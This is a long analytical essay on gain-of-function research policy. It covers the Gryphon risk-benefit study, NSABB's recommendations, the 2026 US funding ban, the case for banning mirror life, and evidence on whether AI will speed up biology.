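- For the flu strains behind the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, the only change that mattered much was drug resistance, and only in rich countries with large stocks of antivirals.
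- For coronaviruses, greater transmissibility could significantly raise the risk of a pandemic. SARS would need a modest increase and MERS a large one.

The worst combination was a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. It would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet found. Every other combination carried less risk than the natural 1918 strain, although Gryphon estimated that an accident with a 1918-like virus could kill 80 million people.

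These results show how much worse one virus is than another, but not how often accidents will happen. For instance, Gryphon estimated that work on pandemic flu at level 3 was about a tenth as likely to cause an infection as work on seasonal flu at level 2. Fouchier noted that Gryphon's estimate of absolute risk was still "hypothetical", so his dispute with Lipsitch and Inglesby remained unresolved.

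The main obstacle was a lack of data on human error. Ritterson (2017), writing for the Gryphon team, identified human error as the dominant part of laboratory risk and described "large and stunning gaps in our knowledge of biosafety". Fairly simple research could fill many of these gaps. In one part of the model, failing to wash hands made it 50 times more likely that an infected worker would mix with the public, but there was little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes of any kind.

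Another gap directly affected the worst-case finding. Casagrande said nobody could calculate how fast a virus would spread in a human city from how much better it spread between caged ferrets. Nobody therefore knew whether the existing ferret-adapted strains already belonged in the dangerous category.

### Theft, sabotage and published methods

Gryphon could not estimate how often someone would steal or deliberately release a virus, so it made this part of the study semi-quantitative. Its analysts collected past incidents at laboratories and worked out which kinds of people could plausibly carry out which kinds of attack. They then ran the resulting infections through the accident model.

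This let Gryphon work out how often an attack would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents, which was one secret infection of a member of the public every 50 to 200 years. The threshold is low because laboratories monitor their workers and can isolate them, whereas nobody is monitoring a stranger infected by an attacker. Using a threshold is a sensible way to handle an unknown probability, since a reader need only judge whether attacks are likely to be more or less frequent than that. Gryphon looked at how often relevant thefts had happened and concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. Thomas Inglesby, speaking at the NSABB meeting recorded in the board's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), doubted that past incidents could predict future misuse at all.

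Gryphon also assessed the danger of publishing results. It asked whether a new trait would help an attacker and whether a method for producing it had already been published. If a method had been published, Gryphon counted no remaining risk. It found little remaining risk for flu by this standard but significant risk for coronaviruses, although a lack of suitable laboratory animals held back such coronavirus research.

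David Relman of Stanford objected that nobody had yet published the best-optimised combinations of traits. Inglesby expected new experiments to reveal new and perhaps easier methods. They were right about future research, because Gryphon's rule works only for research that repeats what is already known. The rule also makes the remaining risk look smaller after each dangerous publication.

### Which benefits needed gain-of-function research

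The benefit assessment was largely qualitative. NSABB had asked how probable each benefit was, but Gryphon lacked the data to estimate this and instead described the barriers that could keep a laboratory result from improving public health.

Its method, which Casagrande explained to NSABB in September 2015, started from a public health problem and worked backwards to possible solutions. One problem was how slowly pandemic vaccines arrive. Vaccine viruses that grow faster would help, and making them counts as gain-of-function research. Newer manufacturing methods, a universal vaccine, or adjuvants (ingredients that let a smaller dose work) could also save time. Each option had its own barriers. For example, regulators might have to license the modified vaccine viruses, and they had so far licensed only one pandemic vaccine with an adjuvant. Gryphon thus applied the same test to the risky research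 and its alternatives, which neither side had done consistently in 2014.

| Type of work | Main benefit | Could other methods provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making flu vaccine viruses grow faster | More vaccine, sooner | Not in the near term |
| Making viruses resist drugs still in development | Evidence needed for the drugs' approval | No |
| Adapting coronaviruses to laboratory animals | Animals in which to test vaccines and drugs | No |
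| Making coronaviruses more harmful to guide the design of treatments | Ideas for new drugs and vaccines | Yes, in part |
| Finding out how flu escapes existing drugs | Advice on treatment and stockpiles | Yes, in part |
| Making animal flu viruses more infectious, transmissible or harmful | Better choice of which strains to prepare for | Largely: other data contributed more, but this work helped when a virus first emerged |

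The work with the strongest claim to be irreplaceable had mostly not caused the controversy. Inglesby, a leading critic, called the use of gain-of-function techniques to increase vaccine yields "logical and beneficial", because they weaken the virus while making it grow better. By contrast, making bird flu more transmissible was the only change that raised its accident risk, and other data contributed more to the main practical benefit of that work. A single judgment on all "gain-of-function research" would hide this difference.

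### Criticism from both sides

Inglesby complained at the January 2016 meeting that the study's broad scope led it to understate the risks and overstate the benefits. He also objected that most of the people Gryphon had interviewed about benefits either supported the research or worked at institutions that did. Gryphon replied that it had investigated every argument in the published debate, for and against. Inglesby wanted vaccine companies to say publicly whether they needed the riskiest work, since almost none had.

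He also noticed that Gryphon had judged risks over five years but benefits with no time limit. This matters because a modified virus or a published method can remain dangerous for as long as a discovery remains useful.

Inglesby and Relman both rejected the 1918 flu as a yardstick, with good reason, because a much less dangerous virus can still kill millions. Inglesby also disputed Gryphon's view that public health measures would contain most outbreaks of a coronavirus that had become as transmissible as flu. Covid-19 later fitted his warning better than Gryphon's view, although one pandemic cannot show what would happen in most outbreaks.

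The study did not consider harm to farming or the wider economy, or how American policy would affect other countries. Its own case studies suggested that the effect on other countries could matter, since the fastest-growing of three similar lines of research had reached about 30 groups in the United States and 70 worldwide.

Supporters of the research had different complaints. Fouchier said the accident model left out the extra safeguards in laboratories like his, and that the benefit assessment excluded long-term and exploratory research. Daniel Jernigan, who directed CDC's influenza division, thought hypothetical accidents had received more weight than the real toll of seasonal flu. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist, said Gryphon had understated the danger of not doing necessary research.

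There was also little time to check the work. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and so examined only the chapter on accidents.

Gryphon expressed risks in numbers and benefits in words, and more time would not have solved this basic problem. There is no way to subtract expected deaths from a benefit described as "uniquely critical". Selgelid had warned that without numbers for the benefits, it might not be clear whether they outweighed the risks, and Fouchier concluded that any weighing would be subjective. Gryphon's study was far more useful for sorting experiments into types than for deciding whether the most dangerous type was worthwhile.

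### Can anyone weigh unpredictable benefits?

Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist at the University of Louisville, argued that nobody can quantify the benefits of basic research for a risk-benefit analysis. According to the National Academies' summary of the December 2014 workshop, he said that basic research often produces benefits late and by accident, and that nobody can predict which breakthroughs will follow from it.

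The benefits of a single experiment are largely unpredictable, but those of research as a whole are less so. An insurer can likewise set a premium for a thousand houses without knowing which one will burn down. Lipsitch and Inglesby observed that scientists and funders constantly judge which projects are likely to yield the most.

Even if Atlas is right, his argument is no reason to treat the unknown benefits as large, because it applies equally to anything else the money could fund. If a million dollars of ferret experiments might lead to an unexpected cure, so might a million dollars of research on a universal vaccine. The unforeseen benefits then roughly cancel out, leaving the foreseeable benefits and the extra risk to weigh. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore wanted a specific reason to expect more unforeseen benefits from the risky work, and they found it hard to imagine one, since such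 benefits are by definition unanticipated.

They dismissed that possibility a little too quickly. Some experiments answer questions that no other method can, and the answers could have uses that would otherwise be unavailable. Unforeseen benefits therefore deserve some weight, but the scientist still has to show that the knowledge is unique and likely to matter. Relman thought that Gryphon had overstated how often it was unique, and that knowledge alone could not justify a large risk to the public.

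Atlas's argument supports using different decision rules for different levels of risk, which fits Fraser's remark that these experiments were an exception within basic research. When an experiment could start a pandemic, funders can reasonably insist on a benefit that someone can name and defend. Unforeseen benefits might then decide the matter only when the known risks and benefits are closely balanced.

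Selgelid discusses a bolder rule, called maximax, which is to choose the option with the best possible outcome, however unlikely it is. He suggests that it may explain some exploratory research and why people buy lottery tickets. But a lottery player risks only a dollar or two of their own money, while a pandemic caused by research would mostly harm people who never agreed to the risk.

### Selgelid's framework and the rules that followed

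Selgelid wrote his ethical analysis to inform NSABB's advice, and in it he proposed judging each study on eight points:

- how important its research question is
- whether it can be expected to answer that question and do more good than harm
- whether less risky research could do as much good, and whether the researchers have reduced the risks
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- how fairly the risks and benefits fall, and whether anyone would compensate the victims
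- how well the decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk
- how good the evidence is
- how far other countries accept the research.

Selgelid meant these as scales, and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. An exceptionally valuable experiment might be acceptable even if its risks were hard to manage. This avoids rejecting good research for one modest failing. But the framework has no weights and no pass mark, so two careful reviewers could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to fund the study.

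NSABB needed a rule for deciding whether a study should go ahead. In its December 2015 draft, the board said that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies might need extra oversight, and that some research should not go ahead if its benefits did not justify its risks. Relman complained that the second finding merely restated the question. He wanted the board to name the experiments that nobody should do, a task it had called difficult in the draft.

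The draft would have applied extra oversight to work that could create a virus that was highly transmissible, highly virulent and resistant to public health measures. Relman and Inglesby both thought the third requirement unnecessary, because such measures often fail against any virus that spreads easily enough. In its final recommendations, NSABB (2016) dropped it as a separate requirement and asked instead whether the virus was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people.

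The board recommended that the government review such proposals before funding them and approve only those that met every condition on a list. The benefits had to justify the risks, the work had to be ethically justifiable, and there could be no safer way to answer the same scientific question equally well. Inglesby had already asked, in response to the draft, who would decide whether the benefits were large enough. The final report left that judgement to the reviewers and did not name any experiment that they should always refuse.

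The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a review process based largely on these recommendations. If proposed research was likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, NIH and the department's other funding agencies had to refer it to a panel of officials and experts. The process exempted surveillance and vaccine production, including work to develop faster-growing vaccine strains. The vaccine exemption matched Gryphon's finding that vaccine work offered a large benefit that was hard to replace.

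The new process kept the narrow test for safer alternatives that the department already applied to H5N1 work, so a researcher could pass the test by choosing a scientific question that only the risky experiment could answer.

Outsiders also struggled to check how reviewers weighed the benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2026 that the department did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. The office noted that the department told other federal bodies the number and risks of projects involving certain higher-risk pathogens, but did not report this more widely. The 2026 US ban has since replaced the 2017 process.

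### What the pause cost

The pause lasted just over three years and could have provided rare evidence about the benefits of the research. If the experiments were as useful as their supporters said, stopping them should have delayed vaccines, weakened surveillance or left important questions unanswered. Subbarao pointed out in January 2016 that nobody had assessed the good or bad effects of the earlier voluntary moratorium or the funding pause.

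The little evidence available suggests that the pause did limited direct harm to research. It affected at most about 18 NIH projects at the start, and officials soon exempted some of them. Casagrande estimated that about 40 American groups had the ability and interest to do gain-of-function research, with median government funding of $1.5 million a year, but much of their work fell outside the pause.

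The most likely losses were in coronavirus research. Gryphon found that adapting these viruses to animals was critical for testing drugs and vaccines. The pause, as originally worded, could cover such work even when it posed little danger of a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who supported the pause, acknowledged that some of the coronavirus and flu studies it covered might not be the kind that worried them. A narrower rule could have avoided some of these losses without allowing the most dangerous experiments.

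Interruptions can also do harm that does not show up in a count of projects. Selgelid cites several scientists who worried that the controversy could hold back important areas of research and that tighter rules would discourage people from entering them. But a serious accident could turn the public against the field, so caution might also protect research.

Whether the pause did more good than harm depends mainly on the accident estimates. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, stopping one laboratory's work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus for three years would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths. By Fouchier's estimate, it would prevent less than one, and even a short delay to a useful vaccine could cause more deaths than that.

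## The 2026 US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

In May 2024 the White House replaced the health department's 2017 review process with a policy for all federal agencies. According to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the policy would require special review for more studies but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Agencies would still decide case by case. Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had opposed the ferret experiments, gave the policy an A minus when he spoke to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

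On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. That June, NIH sent researchers a definition of such research and instructions on suspending or ending projects, according to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story, reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

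Congress was considering its own rules. GAO describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would ban federal research grants to institutions doing certain gain-of-function work, and two bills from March that would create an independent board that could approve or refuse funding. One of the March bills, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), had cleared committee by September. The White House acted first, with a policy dated July 20, 2026 and released on July 28.

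### How the ban works

Research counts as dangerous if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or the vaccines against it
- making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
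- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

It must also be research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. Government policy gives examples such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. These harms are serious, but far smaller than a pandemic that kills millions. The policy does not specify how probable these harms must be.

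This second condition matters because the seven outcomes cover so much ordinary biological research. For example, many laboratories adapt viruses to mice to test vaccines, which changes the species those viruses infect. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of named pathogens, but the new policy applies to any microbe or biological toxin that can cause harm.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
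|---|---|
| Dangerous: meets both conditions | Prohibited |
| Potentially dangerous: "could potentially result in" a listed outcome, with the same possible consequences | Possible after independent review |
| Involves a country or institution on a US list of concern | Prohibited |
| Purely computational | Allowed, unless it involves a country or institution of concern |

Before applying for money, a researcher must state in writing whether the proposal falls into either of the first two categories. If it might, the researcher writes an initial risk-benefit analysis with a committee of at least five people that the university or company sets up. If an agency is considering the project, the researcher and committee add a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides. The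 boards proposed in Congress would have had the power to refuse funding themselves.

If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report the danger can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban covers only federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would require new legislation. The policy indirectly affects some private projects, because institutions that receive federal life-science funding must look for dangerous work paid for by others and report it every year. It only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures.

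### Where the benefits enter

The policy opens by saying that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance", which seems to rule out case-by-case weighing. However, a footnote says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other defences), and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm to society.

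The footnote is attached to the definition of banned research, and the definition of borderline research has no such note. A study could therefore achieve one of the seven outcomes, threaten serious harm and still escape the ban if its medical benefit were large enough. On this reading, the policy bans only research that has already failed a risk-benefit test. The U.S. government's summary supports this by describing the banned work as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". A stricter official could still take "in any circumstance" literally. The first reading fits the text better, but researchers cannot safely rely on it until an agency confirms it.

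The two readings lead to different decisions on some valuable work, such as adapting coronaviruses to laboratory animals, which Gryphon had judged irreplaceable. That work changes which species a virus infects, so if it also threatened serious harm, a strict official would refuse it, but one who followed the footnote might allow it. Both officials would probably refuse the 2011 ferret experiments, because the footnote does not mention knowledge or surveillance, the experiments' main claimed benefits.

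The policy also drops the 2017 process's exemption for surveillance and vaccine production and its test for safer alternatives, both of which were useful. In place of the exemption, it states only that it does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products and medical countermeasures" against biological attack, and it does not define "essential". The old test for alternatives was narrow, but without it a reviewer could credit a risky study with the full value of a vaccine that safer research would also have produced. The new review body will write its own criteria and could correct this.

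### Who estimates the benefits

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work, according to the translation on 虎嗅网. That is true of the agencies, but the first estimate of a project's benefits now comes from the researcher proposing it and the institution that would receive the money. They know the work best and would gain the most from a generous estimate.

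The 2026 policy includes some checks. Committee members may not review research in which they have a conflict of interest, and the policy encourages institutions to include people from the local community. The government's review body can ask for more information and audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. It must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, which partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy. But nobody has to produce an independent estimate of the benefits, like the one Gryphon tried to produce when NIH hired it.

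The penalties create the opposite problem. A researcher could lose five years of funding for misjudging a borderline study but faces no penalty for dropping a valuable one. Applicants therefore have reason to exaggerate the benefits of the studies they submit and to abandon others before submitting them. An audit might catch the exaggeration but would not find the abandoned studies.

The head of an agency can request a faster review, completed within 30 days, if the research is needed to respond to a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or is critical to national security. The potential benefits must also exceed the potential risks. This is the policy's plainest rule for comparing the two, but the agency head has to apply it before the independent body has reviewed the project. The faster review doesn't lift the ban, so research that counts as dangerous would apparently remain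 prohibited even during a pandemic.

### The exemption for computational work

The policy allows scientists to develop biological software and use it to design new forms of biological agents. Restrictions start when a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the White House will instead set up a group of officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

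A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, so it makes sense to apply the strictest control when someone builds the organism. The exemption also protects computer modeling, one of the safer alternatives that Lipsitch and Galvani wanted funders to support. But the policy's definition of harm includes dangerous information, which could cover a published design for a more transmissible virus. Someone with no federal funding could build the virus without any of these reviews.

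Controlling the physical materials would help close this gap. A month before the policy's release, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. They warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept attackers from obtaining biological weapons.

### Objections to the ban

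The strongest criticism came from researchers who feared losing useful work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports robust oversight, but ASM (2026) said that the ban would "inhibit national preparedness" against infectious disease. It also called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. This is a serious fault because the policy bans the first kind and requires a review of the second. Research counts as dangerous if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and as potentially dangerous if experts expect one with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no figure for either threshold, so a researcher who expects a 5% chance of a more transmissible virus cannot tell whether the study is banned or needs a review.

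Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. She said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. Her claim about the government's intentions is hard to test, but the risk of a chilling effect is more plausible, given the policy's broad definitions and heavy penalties.

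Lipsitch's doubts are telling because he has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade. He cautiously supported the executive order when it came out in 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In July 2026 he told Reardon that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the footnote on benefits, an official who accepts every promise of a vaccine could approve almost anything, while one who reads the seven outcomes literally could stop much of ordinary microbiology.

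The projects that NIH paused in 2025 suggest that overreach is a real risk. Some studied the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. It spreads slowly, and antibiotics can usually cure the disease, so scientists do not generally expect it to cause a dangerous new epidemic. There is still a reasonable argument for reviewing some tuberculosis research, since a strain that resisted every antibiotic would be much more dangerous. That argument does not apply to other paused projects, which studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

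Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training to make research safe instead of prohibiting it. Better laboratories would reduce accidents and be worth having under any policy. But they would not stop an attacker from using a published method, and staff can still send out a dangerous sample believing it is harmless.

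Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what gap the new review body would fill (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Infection Control Today, 2026). One answer is that under the 2017 process, the department that funded the research also ran the review.

### The government's defence

The health department (HHS) says the policy preserves research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Its press release quotes Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as saying that the government's duty is to protect Americans, "not fund research that could put them at risk". Taken literally, this would rule out far more than the policy does, since almost any work with a pathogen carries some risk. Bhattacharya (2026) was more measured in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, asking scientists to consider the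 benefits and risks of every experiment, whether or not it counts as high-risk. But Nextgov quotes one of his principles for the policy, that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

The thin record of benefits gives the ban some support. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that work on modified pandemic pathogens had advanced knowledge of how they infect people and cause disease, but found "no broad agreement" on how far the research had led directly to practical results. A funder might reasonably refuse to risk a pandemic for benefits that remain disputed after so many years. But the policy cites no risk-benefit assessment of its seven outcomes, so outsiders cannot check how the government reached its judgment.

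### Weighing each case or banning a whole class

Case-by-case review works well when reviewers can estimate risks and benefits reasonably accurately, but they cannot do this for the most dangerous flu experiments. Expert estimates of the accident risk differed by a factor of about 40 million, so a reviewer could cite one to justify almost any decision. A ban avoids this problem. It also costs less to run, and an enthusiastic applicant cannot talk a reviewer out of it.

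A ban stops some good research, so it suits a class of experiments with grave risks and few benefits that other methods cannot provide. Gryphon's findings suggest that making animal flu viruses more transmissible between mammals is one such class. A ban on that class would have been fairly easy to understand, and reviewers could have weighed everything else.

The 2026 policy instead defines the research it bans by seven broad outcomes, some of which cover work that Gryphon found hard to replace. The footnote allows useful research to avoid the ban, but it also brings back the discretion that a ban is supposed to remove. Researchers face the penalties of a ban and much of the uncertainty of case-by-case review.

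### How far implementation had got

When the policy came out, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the paused projects would stay paused until agencies published guidance and set up the review body. Cobb (2026) confirmed this in August in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The *Science* story reported that NIH had also paused at least several more projects since the first 40.

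The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, but another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. Counted from the release date, the 90-day and 120-day periods ended on October 26 and November 25, 2026. Some reports counted from the date on the document instead and expected the policy to take effect in mid-November.

Both shorter deadlines had passed by early December, but it was not publicly clear whether agencies had met either one. Even if they had, the policy does not allow a borderline proposal to go to an agency until the university has its committee and procedures in place, and universities have until January 2027 to set these up. There was therefore no record yet of how reviewers would weigh a claimed medical benefit.

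NIH is separately revising its ordinary laboratory safety rules. Its draft, described in *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend rules written for genetically engineered material to all biological hazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The public had until October 19 to comment.

### Mirror life

The policy also bans federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which it lists in a footnote as an example of making an agent more harmful. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would use the opposite forms throughout.

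Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell before she changed her mind. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Relman and Inglesby, who had criticised Gryphon's study, were among them. The 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create them.

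Their main worry was that a mirror bacterium might multiply in the body with little resistance. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules. A full response also requires the body to cut an invader's proteins into fragments and show them to immune cells, but the enzymes that do the cutting evolved to work on normal proteins and would struggle with mirror ones. Animals and plants could be vulnerable for similar reasons.

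Mirror bacteria might also be hard to control outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They would have more trouble finding food than normal bacteria do, because most natural sugars would have the wrong form, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, are the same in both forms. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across many plant and animal species, including humans. They opposed even mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards, which could fail or be removed.

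The main practical benefit of a mirror bacterium would be in medicine. The body breaks down mirror-image proteins slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer, and the bacterium might produce them cheaply in large amounts. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and the scientists wanted that research to continue. The organism would therefore mostly add cheaper production, along with whatever biologists would learn from building it, which is a weak reason to risk an infection that might be impossible to reverse.

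Mirror life is a much better candidate for a ban than most of the work covered by the seven outcomes. The category of research is narrow, a safer alternative already provides much of the benefit, and no patient depends on a mirror organism today. The 2024 article estimated that building one was at least a decade away, so a ban now would interrupt little research.

Some scientists think a ban is premature, according to the translation on 虎嗅网, which adds that no government has yet passed a law against this research. They have a point about the evidence, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium or has watched one grow in an animal. A ban would therefore have to rest on forecasts, like the proposed bans on superintelligent AI. The experiment that would settle the question most directly is the one the 2024 article argued against, but research on mirror molecules and ordinary immune systems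 could test parts of the argument more safely.

Deciding where research toward a mirror cell should stop is harder. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, reported a mirror-image enzyme that could make the RNA parts of a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build the proteins in cells. A complete mirror ribosome could make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make. The US ban names only mirror organisms, so it appears to leave agencies free to fund work on mirror ribosomes.

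## The promise that AI will speed up medicine and science

AI companies promise far more for medicine than Fouchier and Kawaoka did. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He called this the "compressed 21st century" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises the hoped-for results as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

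In the 2024 version, the five to ten years began only once someone had built "powerful AI", which Amodei described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to run as millions of copies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* in 2026, he forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which would be between 2031 and 2036. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said on CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade.

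Amodei's main argument was that a tiny number of researchers make many of biology's major discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests that discovery depends more on skill than luck, so millions of highly skilled AI researchers should make many more discoveries. He also accepted that there were limits, and was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

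His forecast requires research to go about ten times faster, which is hard if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose reading, planning and analysis take 70% of a project's time and experiments take 30%. If AI did everything except the experiments instantly, the project would go only about 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the work AI cannot shorten takes no more than a tenth of the original time. Running many projects at once would produce more results each year, but it would require more laboratories, animals and patients, and the first results would take just as long to arrive.

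### Proofs and protein designs

The evidence is strongest for the first step, the models' capability. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. By October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). These results are better evidence than benchmark scores because mathematicians wanted the solutions for their own sake.

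Success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine, though. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. The Google economist Mihai Codreanu draws this contrast in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its models could design new proteins using reasoning and code (OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report,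 compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model. The gap suggests that researchers already had a narrower tool that could do this job at least as well, though it does not prove that RFdiffusion is better, because the two studies were separate.

The second experiment had higher success rates because it started from proteins that already worked. The researchers redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets. They also tested 272 redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 still attached.

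On the computer benchmark MotifBench, OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion 43.7% to 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it. General models may therefore be overtaking specialized ones at this task, although nobody had yet confirmed the internal model's result in a laboratory.

Attachment to a target is still a surrogate measure, because a useful medicine must also reach the right part of the body, last long enough to work, avoid serious side effects and improve the patient's condition.

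### More ideas than laboratories can test

If experiments limit the pace of discovery, better models should leave scientists with a growing backlog of untested ideas. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this when they surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

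People who save time by using AI spend part of it checking the AI's work. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checks, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left.

These are the scientists' own estimates. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Many of the researchers worked for Google, which sells AI. The finding about bottlenecks is more persuasive than the estimates of hours saved because it is less flattering to AI.

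Robots could shorten the queue for experiments. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots could automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be extremely expensive. More generally, Codreanu says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that tasks AI does less well still hold back discovery.

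Two AI companies have studied how scientists use their products. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics using OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Its main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well and less on the problems they consider hardest.

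The OpenAI study also surveyed 250 people, who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI, and found that 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey measured expectations, not whether discovery had actually sped up.

More papers and ideas may not speed up progress by the same amount. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI tools increased the impact of individual scientists but narrowed the range of subjects studied across science. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked 26 models to suggest hypotheses for real research puzzles. None spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which human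 scientists do more readily. This weakness matters because a laboratory with a long queue of ideas to test needs help deciding which to drop.

### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

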